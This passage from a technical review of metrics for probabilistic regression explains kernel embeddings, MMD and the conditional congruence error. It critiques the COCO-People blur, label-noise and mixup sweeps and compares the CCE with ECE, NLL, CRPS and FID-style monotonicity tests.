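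Two equal outputs have a similarity of 1. The similarity falls towards 0 as the outputs move apart, and it falls faster when γ is larger. With γ = 0.015, counts of 12 and 2 have a similarity of exp(−1.5), or about 0.22.

The mean embedding of a distribution P is a curve. Its height at t is the average similarity between t and a random draw from P:

μ_P(t) = E_{Y∼P} [ k(Y, t) ]

If markets always contain 12 people, the curve has height 1 at t = 12 and 0.22 at t = 2. If markets contain 12 or 2 people with equal probability, the curve has height 0.61 at both values of t.

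The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two such curves, measured in the space of functions that belongs to the kernel. Its square contains only average similarities, so it can be computed without the curves themselves:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(Y, Z)] + E[k(Z, Z′)]

Here Y and Y′ are independent draws from P, and Z and Z′ are independent draws from Q. For the two market distributions, the squared MMD is 1 − 2(0.61) + 0.61 = 0.39, so the MMD is 0.62.

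An MMD of zero proves that two distributions are equal only if the kernel is characteristic, meaning that it never gives two different distributions the same embedding (Park and Muandet, 2020, *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*). The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the cubic kernel (yy′ + 1)³ is not, because its embeddings depend only on the averages of Y, Y² and Y³. For example, it gives the same embedding to a standard normal distribution and to one that takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

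### Bringing in the input

The conditional mean embedding is the mean embedding of P(Y|X = x), so there is one curve for each input. Park and Muandet estimate it by a regression that predicts a curve instead of a number. Each example (xᵢ, yᵢ) contributes the curve k(yᵢ, ·), and the estimate at x is a weighted sum of these curves, with weights:

a(x) = (K_X + nλI)⁻¹ k_X(x)

The column k_X(x) lists the similarity of x to each of the n inputs, measured by a second kernel. K_X is the n-by-n matrix of similarities among those inputs, and I is the identity matrix. Examples whose inputs resemble x get large weights, and the inverse divides weight among near-duplicates. The regularizer λ is a small positive number that keeps the estimate from depending too heavily on any single example.

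Park and Muandet define the maximum conditional mean discrepancy (MCMD) at x as the distance between two conditional mean embeddings at x. They estimate its square from two samples, the second with m pairs (x′ⱼ, y′ⱼ), its own regularizer λ′ and its own weights a′:

MCMD²(x) = aᵀK_YY a − 2aᵀK_YY′ a′ + a′ᵀK_Y′Y′ a′

K_YY contains the similarities among the outputs of the first sample, K_Y′Y′ those among the outputs of the second, and K_YY′ those between the outputs of the two samples. The three terms correspond to those of the MMD, but use weighted sums instead of plain averages.

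### The algorithm, and four photographs

To compute the CCE for a model, Young and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Convert each test input to a vector. For images they use CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions.
2. Draw one output y′ᵢ from the model's predictive distribution at each test input, and pair it with the same vector.
3. At each test input, estimate the MCMD between the observed pairs and the drawn pairs. This is the CCE at that input.
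4. Average over the test inputs to get a single score, the mean CCE.

Since the drawn outputs share their inputs with the observed ones, and both regularizers have the same value, the two sets of weights are equal and the formula becomes shorter:

CCE²(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ [ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2k(yᵢ, y′ⱼ) + k(y′ᵢ, y′ⱼ) ]

Suppose the test set has four photographs: two of markets with 12 people each and two of side streets with 2 people each. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a simple rule instead of CLIP and its kernel: two photographs have similarity 1 if they show the same kind of scene and 0 otherwise. Young and colleagues set γ to 1/(2σ̂²), where σ̂² is the sample variance of the test outputs. Here σ̂² is 33.3, so γ is 0.015, the value used above. With λ = 0.1, nλ is 0.4. At a market, each market photograph has weight 1/(2 + 0.4) = 0.417 and each side-street photograph has weight 0.

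Suppose the model draws counts of 12 and 2 for the markets, and 2 and 2 for the side streets. At each market, the weighted similarities sum to 0.694 among observed counts, 0.425 between observed and drawn counts, and 0.425 among drawn counts. The squared CCE is 0.694 − 2(0.425) + 0.425 = 0.27, so the CCE is 0.52. The CCE at each side street is zero, so the mean over the four photographs is 0.26.

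A model that ignores its input might draw 12 and 2 for each kind of scene. Its four draws match the four observed counts exactly when pooled, so the MMD between them is zero, but its mean CCE is 0.52.

For real images, Young and colleagues compare the CLIP vectors with a polynomial kernel of degree 3, where d is the number of entries in a vector:

k(x, x′) = (xᵀx′/d + 1)³

Their other defaults are the Gaussian output kernel, a regularizer of 0.1 and a single draw per test input.

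### How much the settings matter

Young and colleagues first checked the MCMD on simulated data, comparing 1,000 pairs from a known process with 500 pairs from altered versions. The MCMD rose when the means differed and when only the spreads did, and a wrong mean raised it more if the variance was small. They then trained four small networks on simulated counts that vary little over part of the input range. Poisson and negative binomial outputs can't represent such a small variance, and the CCE of those two networks was highest in that part of the range. The CCE was close to zero for the networks with Gaussian and double Poisson outputs, which can represent it.

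The regularizer λ strongly affects the score. At λ = 0.001, single data points produced spikes in the MCMD. As λ grew, the curve became smoother and sank towards zero, whatever the true difference. Young and colleagues found values of 0.05 to 0.1 reasonable. On COCO-People, the mean CCE of three models also shrank as λ grew, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. The CCE is therefore better supported as a way to rank models under fixed settings than as an absolute measure of fit.

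Gaussian, Laplacian and polynomial kernels mostly showed the largest differences between two simulated distributions in the same places, and the polynomial kernel gave the smoothest curve. Young and colleagues suspect that the choice of kernel matters less than the kernel's settings. They recommend taking one draw per input, because varying the number from one to five made little difference for three models that predict age from face photographs.

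Memory use grows with the square of the number of test examples, because each table contains a similarity for every pair. About 12,000 examples needed roughly 10 GB at peak, so 24,000 would need about 40 GB. For larger test sets, Young and colleagues suggest scoring a random subset. In their simulations, scoring a quarter of the data left the ranking of the four networks largely unchanged, although the scores of smaller subsets varied more between draws.

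Even a perfect model has a CCE above zero on a finite test set, because its draws differ from the observed outputs by chance. From the shortened formula, the expected squared CCE of a perfect model is:

E[CCE²(x)] = 2(1 − κ) Σᵢ aᵢ²

Here κ is the average similarity between two independent outputs for the same kind of input. Suppose markets contain 12 or 2 people with equal probability, and the model predicts exactly that distribution. With the output kernel used above and two markets among four photographs, the model's root-mean-square CCE at a market is 0.52, as high as the faulty model's score in the worked example. With 200 markets among 400 photographs, it is 0.05. A sweep should therefore keep the test set the same size, and a small rise in CCE is hard to interpret without comparing it to this noise level. Noisier labels also raise this level because they make κ smaller.

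### What the guarantee covers

Park and Muandet proved that the MCMD is zero at almost every input if and only if the two conditional distributions are equal at almost every input, and this theorem is the theoretical justification for the CCE. Young and colleagues restate the theorem with the condition that both kernels are characteristic. Their default settings use a cubic kernel on CLIP vectors, which is not characteristic, so the theorem as they state it wouldn't apply.

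The original theorem has a weaker condition, requiring only the output kernel to be characteristic, which the Gaussian kernel is. The exact MCMD does not depend on the input kernel, because the conditional mean embedding at x is defined without comparing inputs. The input kernel is needed only to estimate the embedding from data.

Park and Muandet prove that the estimated embedding converges under further conditions: both kernels are bounded, the input kernel is universal (flexible enough to approximate any reasonable dependence on the input), and λ shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. The default estimate used by Young and colleagues lacks this guarantee, however large the test set, because its cubic kernel is not universal and λ stays at 0.1.

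The cubic kernel's effect depends on the length of the vectors. For a single input variable, a cubic has only four coefficients and can't follow a model whose predictions alternate between too high and too low over many narrow bands. For vectors with 512 entries, a common length for CLIP, a cubic has more than 22 million coefficients, so inflexibility is a much smaller concern.

Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026) show such a failure in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, using one input variable and a polynomial kernel of degree 2. The average outputs of the two samples differed by ½x², which this kernel can fit, but both averages also contained a rapid wave that it could not fit. Because the samples had different input distributions, the two fits got the wave wrong in different ways, and the estimated difference missed the true one even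 with 500 examples in each sample. In the CCE both samples have the same inputs, so errors of this kind cancel out, though the CCE would still miss a wave in the difference itself.

The scale of the vectors can also cause problems. Users of CLIP often rescale its vectors to length 1. With 512 entries, xᵀx′/d then lies between −1/512 and 1/512, and the default kernel gives every pair of images a value between 0.994 and 1.006, making them all almost equally similar. A regularizer of 0.1 would suppress nearly all the remaining differences. The CCE would then be close to the MMD between the pooled outputs, and a model that ignores its inputs would again score near zero. This is a deduction from the formula, not a reported failure. A tester can rule it out by checking how much the kernel values vary across pairs.

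CLIP may also discard information that the output depends on. If a photograph of five people on a bench and one of six have the same CLIP vector, the method can only compare the average distribution of the observed counts for the two photographs with the average of the model's predictions. A model that is right about both passes, but so does one that predicts six for the first and five for the second. In general, the embedding and the input kernel can hide real errors, but it follows from the formula that they cannot make a correct model look wrong, apart from the noise described above.

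Young and colleagues also compute the CCE at new inputs without labels, using the labelled validation set as the reference data. In one simulation, where the new inputs came from the same distribution as the reference data, they withheld predictions wherever the CCE exceeded a threshold. They consider the CCE a useful guide to which predictions are unreliable.

This use is riskier under a shift. The model's draws come from its predictions at the reference inputs, so its prediction at the new input does not affect the score. Two models that agree on the validation set but disagree completely about a new photograph have the same expected CCE for that photograph. A change in P(Y|X) after the validation data were collected does not affect the score either.

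With a Gaussian input kernel, the score can even fall far from the reference data, where the model is least tested. Every entry of k_X(x) approaches zero there, so all the weights do too. Both embeddings shrink to the zero curve, and the distance between them shrinks to zero. With γ = 0.5, the value Young and colleagues use for one-dimensional inputs, a point 3 units away has a similarity of only 0.011. In the example with four photographs, a picture of a beach has no similarity to any reference photograph, so its prediction would get a perfect score of zero and pass a rule that accepts predictions with a low CCE. The default cubic kernel doesn't approach zero far from the data, but the score there is an extrapolated cubic, which could be too high or too low.

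### Which inputs count most

The same shrinkage occurs to a lesser degree inside the data. With the simple scene kernel and a large test set, the CCE at one kind of scene is the MMD between observed and predicted counts there, multiplied by p/(p + λ), where p is that kind's share of the test set. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.86 for scenes that make up 60% of the test set, 0.67 at 20% and 0.09 at 1%. Adding photographs does not reduce the shrinkage unless it raises p.

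This affects how the CCE responds to covariate shift. The earlier model was right about side streets but gave markets a 0.5 probability of 12 people when the true probability was 0.9. When the share of markets rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the model's mismatch by KL divergence triples, while its mean CCE rises almost fourfold, from 0.07 to 0.27. Most of the rise in CCE comes from the larger share of markets, but the CCE at each market photograph also increases, from 0.36 to 0.45, although neither the prediction nor the true distribution there has changed. For a model that is right everywhere, the CCE stays at its noise level. A rise under pure covariate shift therefore indicates a fault in the model, but the size of the rise also depends on how common the affected inputs are.

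The output kernel also changes slightly, because γ depends on the variance of the test labels. In a sweep that adds label noise, each severity would have its own γ. A tester can avoid this by setting γ once, on the clean test set.

Moskvichev and colleagues organise kernel distances between conditional distributions by how they weight inputs, in a family whose members they call levels. Level 0 ignores how common each input is. Level 1 averages the squared distance between the two conditional embeddings over the inputs, so common inputs count for more. Level 2 compares the joint distributions of inputs and outputs, which increases the weight of common inputs further. A single formula covers all the levels, including fractional ones:

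CMMDₛ² = Σᵢ σᵢˢ ‖Δφᵢ‖²

Here each φᵢ is a direction in the feature space of the input kernel, σᵢ measures how strongly the inputs are represented in that direction, and ‖Δφᵢ‖ is the size of the difference between the two conditional distributions along it. With a finite set of inputs and a kernel that treats different inputs as unrelated, σᵢ is the probability of input i. The levels then weight the squared distance by that probability to the power 0, 1 or 2.

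Their example has three inputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, a yes-or-no output, and three models that make different errors. The last column of the table shows the same numbers averaged as in the CCE, with λ = 0.1 and unlimited data.

| | Error in predicted probability, by input | Level 0, squared | Level 1, squared | Level 2, squared | Mean CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.0092 | 0.112 |
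| Model 2 | 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.0026 | 0.046 |
| Model 3 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.021 |

Each level prefers a different model, and Moskvichev and colleagues conclude that the question of which model is best is "not well-posed" until someone chooses a weighting. Here the mean CCE ranks the models as level 2 does, even though it looks most like level 1 because it averages over the test inputs. The main reason is that it averages plain distances instead of squared ones, so a single large error at a rare input adds less to the mean. The regularizer also halves that error. A tester who worries about rare but severe failures should therefore look at the CCE values at individual inputs as well as their mean.

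Level 0 doesn't depend on the input distribution, so it would suit a tester who wants a score that doesn't change under pure covariate shift, but it is harder to estimate. In simulations by Moskvichev and colleagues, tests based on level 0 kept their power best as the centre of the inputs moved, but lost it fastest as the number of dimensions grew. This is discouraging for images, because CLIP describes each one with hundreds of numbers. The level 0 estimates in those simulations also use the same kind of regularized regression, so in practice they would still depend somewhat on how common each input is.

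A related measure, the kernel calibration error, conditions on the prediction instead of the input. *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2021) defines it by comparing the joint distribution of predictions and observed outputs with that of predictions and outputs sampled from those predictions. It is stricter than checking quantiles, but a model that always predicts P(Y) still passes, because its prediction is the same for every input and the observed outputs as a whole follow P(Y).

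Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, estimate the square of level 1 without any matrix inverse or regularizer. For each test example i they find the K examples with the closest inputs, and for each such neighbour j they calculate:

H = k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + k(y′ᵢ, y′ⱼ) − k(yᵢ, y′ⱼ) − k(yⱼ, y′ᵢ)

H is then averaged over all neighbours and all examples. The running time grows slightly faster than the number of examples, whereas inverting a similarity matrix takes time proportional to the cube of that number.

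The method never compares an example with itself, so the estimate averages zero when the model is correct, and it can be negative by chance. In the example with four photographs and one neighbour each, H is zero at the markets, where the squared CCE was 0.27. The model drew the right count for one market and the wrong count for the other, which isn't yet evidence of a consistent error. If the model had drawn 2 for both markets, H would be 1.55.

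Chatterjee and colleagues also give a test of whether a value is larger than chance would produce, which works for any model that can generate samples. The tester draws a reference output from the model at every test input, and then, say, 99 further sets of outputs. Comparing each set with the reference gives 99 values for the case where both sides come from the model. The tester then compares the observed outputs with the same reference. If the resulting value is further from zero than all 99, the p-value is 0.01. The rate of false alarms stays below the chosen level for a test set of any size, so a tester could repeat the test at each severity in a sweep to find where the misfit first exceeds sampling noise.

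## Counting people in blurred, relabelled and mixed photographs

Nobody can check the CCE against the true distribution of counts for photographs, so Young and colleagues test it indirectly. They damage the COCO-People test data in steps and check whether the score rises. They run three sweeps, which they describe as perturbing P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) in turn.

The experiment and its scores come from the October 2024 revision of *Beyond Calibration*. A later version, *Assessing the Probabilistic Fit of Neural Regressors via Conditional Congruence* (Young, Edgren and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In the abstract posted in October 2025, Young and colleagues claim four properties for the CCE: correctness, monotonicity, reliability and robustness. The sweeps test monotonicity, which means that the score rises as the perturbation gets stronger.

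### One backbone, three kinds of prediction

Young and colleagues use 70% of the photographs for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. All three networks use a vision transformer as their backbone. It divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and computes how the patches relate to each other. The backbone starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two small layers then turn its output into the parameters of a distribution over counts.

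The networks differ in which distributions they can express. The Poisson network's variance always equals its mean, so when it predicts a mean of ten people, its standard deviation must be about 3.2, even if all ten are in plain view and a careful viewer would be unlikely to miscount by even one.

The Gaussian network predicts its variance separately from its mean, so it can express as much or as little uncertainty as the photograph warrants, but it also assigns probability to impossible counts. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, 16% of the probability lies below zero. Young and colleagues train the network with the β-Gaussian loss of Seitzer and colleagues. Under the ordinary NLL, the gradient for the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance, so a network can predict a large variance for a difficult photograph and stop learning its mean. Multiplying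 each example's loss by the predicted variance to the power β weakens this effect. With β = 0.5, the value used in the sweeps, the error is divided by the standard deviation instead.

The third network outputs the parameters of a Double Poisson distribution, which covers only whole numbers from zero upwards but has a second parameter for its width. Young, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks*, introduced this network and the COCO-People task. With parameters μ and γ, the distribution has approximately:

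mean = μ

variance = μ/γ

For ten people in plain view, γ = 10 gives a standard deviation of 1. In a murky picture with the same mean count, γ = 0.5 gives 4.5. With γ = 1, the distribution is an ordinary Poisson.

The Double Poisson paper calls a model fully heteroscedastic if its variance depends on the input and can take any positive value at any mean. Gaussian networks meet this definition, but Poisson and negative binomial networks do not. The Double Poisson network meets it only where the approximate formulas hold. They must fail for some small variances, because a distribution over whole numbers with a mean of 2.5 cannot have a variance below 0.25.

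### The three sweeps

At each severity, Young and colleagues perturb the test set, take one draw per photograph from the frozen network's predictive distribution, and compute the mean CCE. They run five trials per setting and plot the mean and standard deviation. The trials repeat the perturbation and scoring but not the training, so the standard deviation does not include variation between training runs of the same network.

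| Perturbation | Part that it is meant to change | Severities plotted | Mean CCE, approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur of the image | Input marginal | Blur width up to 10 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Gaussian noise on the label | Output marginal | Noise mean from 1 to 5 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Mixup of images and labels | Conditional distribution | Weight on the second example from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.14 |

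The mean CCE rose smoothly for all three networks in all three sweeps. The curves don't include the untouched test set, for which Young and colleagues separately report scores of 0.061 for the Poisson network, 0.072 for the β-Gaussian and 0.075 for the Double Poisson.

The ranges in the table don't show which kind of shift is worst, because the severity scales have no common unit. For example, we can't say whether a blur of width 10 is a larger change than adding five people to every label.

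The plots also show only the CCE, so the sweeps are not evidence for the argument Young and colleagues make elsewhere in the paper that the ECE and the NLL have serious weaknesses. The ECE and NLL might have risen just as smoothly.

### What a rise under blur means

Young and colleagues conclude that the CCE "can identify misalignment" in both the conditional distribution and the marginals. This is misleading for P(X), because a counting network doesn't predict which images will occur and so has no P(X) of its own to be misaligned with the data. The CCE also pairs the observed and drawn counts with the same image vectors, so it always measures a difference between two sets of outputs.

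The CCE rises because the networks fit blurred photographs badly. If a network widened its predictions by the right amount as the pictures became harder to read, its CCE would stay at the noise level. This is an advantage over the RMSE and the NLL, which would rise even for that network because blur destroys information.

A tester can't determine what went wrong from a single distance such as the CCE. If Young and colleagues blurred the pictures at the backbone's input size, a blur width of 10 spreads each point over about 24 pixels, more than one patch, so small figures in a crowd disappear. The networks may then undercount, or they may count as well as possible but remain too confident. Plotting the average signed error and the coverage next to the CCE would distinguish these cases.

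Blur also affects the CCE calculation, because Young and colleagues' algorithm uses CLIP to convert the test inputs to vectors, and in this sweep those inputs are blurred. If blur makes the vectors of different scenes more alike, the CCE compares averages over broader groups of photographs, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel. The true misfit could therefore grow faster than the curve does. A tester could check this by also computing the vectors from the sharp originals, though the score would then measure fit given the scene rather than the blurred picture the network received.

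Young and colleagues also write that the effect is "invariant to the choice of model". It held for their three networks, which share a backbone and were all trained on the same photographs. It doesn't hold for every model, as the straight line Y = 3X + ε shows. For normal distributions, the kernel distance behind the CCE has an exact formula. If the difference between two independent outputs is normal with mean δ and variance w, their average similarity is:

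E[k] = √( s² / (s² + w) ) · exp( −δ² / (2(s² + w)) )

Here s² is the variance of the test labels, which by default sets the width of the output kernel. The table gives the root-mean-square distance over the inputs, without regularization or sampling noise, for the correct model N(3x, 1) and the input-blind model N(0, 10).

| Test data | Correct model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.58 |
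| Input noise, variance 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 2 added to every label | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Mixup, weight ½ | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Input noise, the nearest counterpart to blur, raises the distance for the correct model and lowers it for the blind one, and the blind model ends up with the better score. The blind model's fit also improved by KL divergence, so this result is not a defect of the kernel distance. A metric of fit should reflect that improvement, and a tester who required the distance to rise for every model would reject a metric that was working correctly.

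### Labels that are no longer counts

According to the caption of the label-noise plot, the noise has a constant standard deviation of 1, which suggests that the sweep raises the mean of the noise. If so, the perturbation mostly adds the same offset to every label. At a severity of 5, for example, a photograph of 3 people would get a label of about 8, give or take 1.

An offset is an easy test because it makes every prediction too low, so the errors don't cancel when a metric pools them over the test set. On the straight line, adding 2 to every label produced the largest ECE of any perturbation. Even comparing the average label with the average prediction would detect this offset. The CCE was designed to find errors that pooled scores miss, and this sweep contains hardly any such errors.

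Label noise with a mean of zero and a growing spread would test the metric harder, because it can improve the fit of a model that predicts too much variance, as it did on the straight line. Suppose the true count in a certain kind of picture has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A Poisson network that predicts the right mean also predicts a variance of 10, while the true variance is 1. Label noise with a standard deviation of 3 would add 9 to the true variance, making it match the network's. A faithful metric should therefore fall until the noise's standard deviation reaches 3, then rise.

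Gaussian noise also turns whole-number labels into fractions and sometimes negative numbers. If a photograph shows one person and the noise has a mean of 1, the label is below zero about 2% of the time. The Poisson and Double Poisson networks assign zero probability to a label of 3.7, so their NLL is infinite. The CCE can still be computed because it requires only the similarity between two numbers, and the Gaussian kernel is defined for any pair. Young and colleagues could therefore run all three networks through the same sweep without changing the labels further.

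This advantage is real but not unique to the CCE. The ECE still works, since a cumulative distribution has a value at 3.7 (for counts, the same value as at 3). So does the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the Double Poisson paper uses. It measures the squared gap between the model's cumulative distribution F and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed output y:

CRPS = ∫ ( F(t) − 1[t ≥ y] )² dt

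When a model gives all its probability to one count, the CRPS equals the absolute error. A tester who prefers the NLL could round the noisy labels and set negative ones to zero, though this would change the perturbation slightly. Scoring count models on fractional labels is also odd, because no count model could predict them exactly.

### Mixing up to the halfway point

For the mixup sweep, Young and colleagues replace each pair of examples with (1 − α) times one plus α times the other, for both image and label. They rightly plot weights only up to α = 0.5. Mixing photograph A with photograph B at α = 0.7 gives the same result as mixing B with A at α = 0.3, so for random pairs the weights above 0.5 repeat those below. If the sweep ran from 0 to 1, the curve would rise and then fall back, and the fall would not be evidence about the metric.

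The CCE range is narrowest here, about 0.07 to 0.14. Some of the rise may come from the score's settings. Mixing pulls the labels towards their average, and at α = 0.5 it halves their variance when pairs are random. By default, the output kernel's width depends on that variance, so the kernel narrows and the same error raises the score more. On the straight line, the correct model's distance at equal weights is 0.06 with the default width, but 0.04 with the width fixed on clean labels.

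Mixup is nevertheless the sweep where a comparison with other metrics would have been most informative. In the straight-line example, equal mixing lowered the correct model's NLL but raised its kernel distance. If the networks on COCO-People behaved the same way, the CCE would have revealed a misfit even as the NLL improved. But blending two photographs may instead degrade the networks' predictions so much that every score gets worse, and we can't tell which happened without the other metrics' curves.

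### Seven models on untouched photographs

Young and colleagues do compare the metrics on clean data, with seven networks. Three are those from the sweeps, one is a negative binomial network, and the other three are more Gaussian networks. Of these Gaussian networks, one is plain, the "faithful" one keeps errors in the variance from disturbing the part of the network that learns the mean, and the "natural" one outputs a different pair of parameters. The last column gives the CRPS for the same seven types from the Double Poisson paper, which used the same backbone but separate training runs. Lower is better throughout.

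| Network | ECE | NLL | Mean CCE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.088 | 2.316 | 0.061 | 0.851 |
| Negative binomial | 0.067 | 2.248 | 0.072 | 0.867 |
| Double Poisson | 0.052 | 2.270 | 0.075 | 0.810 |
| β-Gaussian | 0.055 | 2.374 | 0.072 | 0.786 |
| Natural Gaussian | 0.057 | 2.298 | 0.081 | 0.848 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.078 | 2.411 | 0.125 | 0.866 |
| Faithful Gaussian | 0.081 | 2.650 | 0.140 | 0.879 |

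A different model is best on each of the four metrics. The Double Poisson network has the best ECE, the negative binomial the best NLL, the Poisson the best CCE and the β-Gaussian the best CRPS. The Poisson network also has the worst ECE, while the faithful Gaussian is worst on the other three metrics.

Young and colleagues nevertheless report "broad agreement" among the CCE, ECE and NLL across their datasets, and say that the best model by CCE also has the best or nearly the best ECE. This is a fair description of the results on FG-Net and AAF, two collections of faces labelled with ages. The negative binomial network has the lowest ECE and CCE on both. The rank correlation between the two metrics, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.82 on FG-Net and 0.85 on AAF.

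On COCO-People the same correlation is 0.04. Removing the Poisson network raises it to 0.67, so one model accounts for most of the disagreement. On EVA, a set of photographs scored for appeal, Young and colleagues compared only four Gaussian networks. The faithful version has the best ECE (0.148) and the worst CCE (0.100). Its CCE is barely distinguishable from the plain version's 0.086, however, because the standard deviations across trials are 0.007 and 0.009.

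Of two imperfect models, the one with lower error isn't necessarily better calibrated. The extreme case is the input-blind model, which is perfectly calibrated on clean data. Young and colleagues expected the two metrics to agree because a model that is right at every input must also be calibrated, but that only links the metrics at zero error.

The Poisson result is still puzzling, because the Double Poisson family contains every Poisson distribution, so the more flexible network could have made the same predictions as the Poisson network and matched its CCE. The 0.014 gap between them is also large compared with the standard deviation of 0.001 across trials. But those trials rescore the same trained networks, so they leave out the variation that training adds. The Double Poisson paper reports five training runs for each type of network. On COCO-People, the CRPS of its Double Poisson networks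 had a standard deviation of 0.03 across those runs, not much less than their lead of 0.041 over the Poisson networks. A few more training runs might change the order of the CCE scores too.

The ECE's known bias against count models may have raised the Poisson network's ECE, but this is an incomplete explanation because the Double Poisson network is also a count model and has the lowest ECE of all.

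The CCE may also be fairly insensitive to the width of a prediction when counts are small, because the output kernel is as wide as the spread of counts over the whole test set. Suppose that spread is 4 people, and that for some kind of picture the true count has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the counts are roughly normal, a model with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.4 is at a kernel distance of 0.08 from the truth, compared with 0.24 for a model with the right standard deviation but a mean one person too high. The Poisson network's typical fault, a width it can't adjust, would then have little effect on its score, and slightly better means could put it first. Nobody has tested this explanation, but repeating the comparison with a narrower kernel would be a way to do so.

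The CCE penalizes the Poisson network where counts are large. Young and colleagues found that the photographs with the highest CCE for this network, 0.076 to 0.080, showed crowded scenes. They suspect the cause is the fixed link between mean and variance. The lowest values for any photograph were about 0.044. The best and worst photographs in the test set therefore differ by less than a factor of two, which suggests that the default settings smooth the score strongly.

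When networks are scored on the same test labels, differences in their average NLL, CRPS and CCE all reflect mismatch between model and test data, but each score measures that mismatch differently. This is only roughly true of the NLL across the table, because the Gaussian networks give densities and the others give probabilities. The disagreement between the scores therefore needn't mean that any of them is faulty. The NLL heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to the true count, the CRPS depends on how many people a prediction is off by, and the CCE compares smoothed averages over similar pictures. Someone choosing a network for COCO-People has to decide which of these errors matters.

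### Monotonicity as a test of a metric

The idea of judging a metric by its response to growing damage has a precedent in the evaluation of image generators. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which became the standard score for generated images. An image-recognition network called Inception converts the real and the generated images to vectors. The FID then compares the means m and covariance matrices C of the two sets, with the subscript w marking the real images:

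FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^{1/2} )

To show that the FID tracks image quality, Heusel and colleagues took 50,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and damaged them in six ways: noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, black and white specks, and the replacement of some faces by unrelated pictures. Each kind of damage had four levels, starting from none; for blur, the widths were 0, 1, 2 and 4. The FID rose at each step for all six kinds of damage.

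They also scored the same images with the Inception Score, the leading metric of the time. It is high when a classifier confidently assigns each image to a class and the images together cover many classes, and it doesn't use the real data. As the damage increased, the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. Because of this comparison, the new metric's rising curve was evidence that it was better than the old one. The COCO-People sweeps include no such comparison.

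The test also suits image generators better than regression. A generator's images are supposed to match the real ones, so the metric should measure the distance between the two sets. Damaged photographs stand in for a generator's output, and more damage means a worse generator by construction. In regression, the damaged photographs are the test data, and the model is what is being evaluated. More damage shifts the data further, but the model's fit can get worse, stay the same or improve.

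Testers can therefore reasonably require monotonicity only where they have grounds to think that the fit gets worse at each step. This is plausible for three networks trained on sharp photographs and tested on heavily blurred ones. Young and colleagues don't run the opposite check on COCO-People, which would apply a shift, such as reweighting by brightness, under which a well-fitted model's score should stay nearly flat.

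More recent work measures how reliably a metric gets the order right. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a successor to the FID. It projects the image vectors onto many random directions, sorts the values along each one and compares the two sorted lists. For a distance Δ between the real images and images perturbed at levels ε₁ < … < ε_k, they define the error of a metric as the probability that it fails to order all the levels:

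error = 1 − P( Δ(ε₁) ≤ Δ(ε₂) ≤ … ≤ Δ(ε_k) )

They estimate it from 512 independent trials at each sample size. Their perturbations are much milder than those of 2017: blur widths from 0.2 to 1, squares at 5% to 20% opacity, and faces replacing 1% to 10% of the images. With samples of 5,000 images or more, the new metric ordered the levels as reliably as the MMD, the kernel distance that the CCE builds on, and the FID did worse on all three perturbations.

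The FID, which rose steadily with severity in 2017, misorders severities more often than its rivals when the steps between them are small and samples are limited. A smooth curve depends on how far apart the tester places the severities and how much data goes into each point. Berthet and colleagues also exploit a weakness that testing increasing levels of blur or noise would not reveal. The FID uses only means and covariances, so an artificial set of vectors that matches the real ones in both scores zero, however different it is otherwise.

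Young and colleagues don't report an ordering error for the CCE, and five trials would be too few to measure a small one directly, but the spread of their clean scores allows a rough estimate. Suppose the scores at two neighbouring severities vary independently and roughly normally, each with standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by d. A single trial then puts them in the wrong order with probability Φ(−d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. On COCO-People, σ is about 0.001, so two severities whose average scores differ by 0.005 would swap about once in 5,000 trials. On FG-Net, a far smaller collection, the Poisson network's σ is 0.011, and two severities with the same difference would swap in more than a third of trials.

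## Scoring models across severities: corrupted tables and predicted trajectories

Unlike the COCO-People sweeps, which tested a metric, most published sweeps compare models. For example, *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) compares three models on regression, recording their error and calibration on tables of measurements corrupted in five ways.

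A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Conditioning it on training data gives a normal predictive distribution at each new input. A deep Gaussian process stacks several Gaussian processes, so that each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Its predictions have no exact formula, so the usual version estimates them by passing random draws through the layers. The second model in the comparison, the deep sigma point process, replaces the random draws with a few learned points. This study uses eight, so the model predicts a weighted mixture of eight normal distributions. The third model, a deep ensemble, combines the means and variances predicted by several neural networks trained from different random starts.

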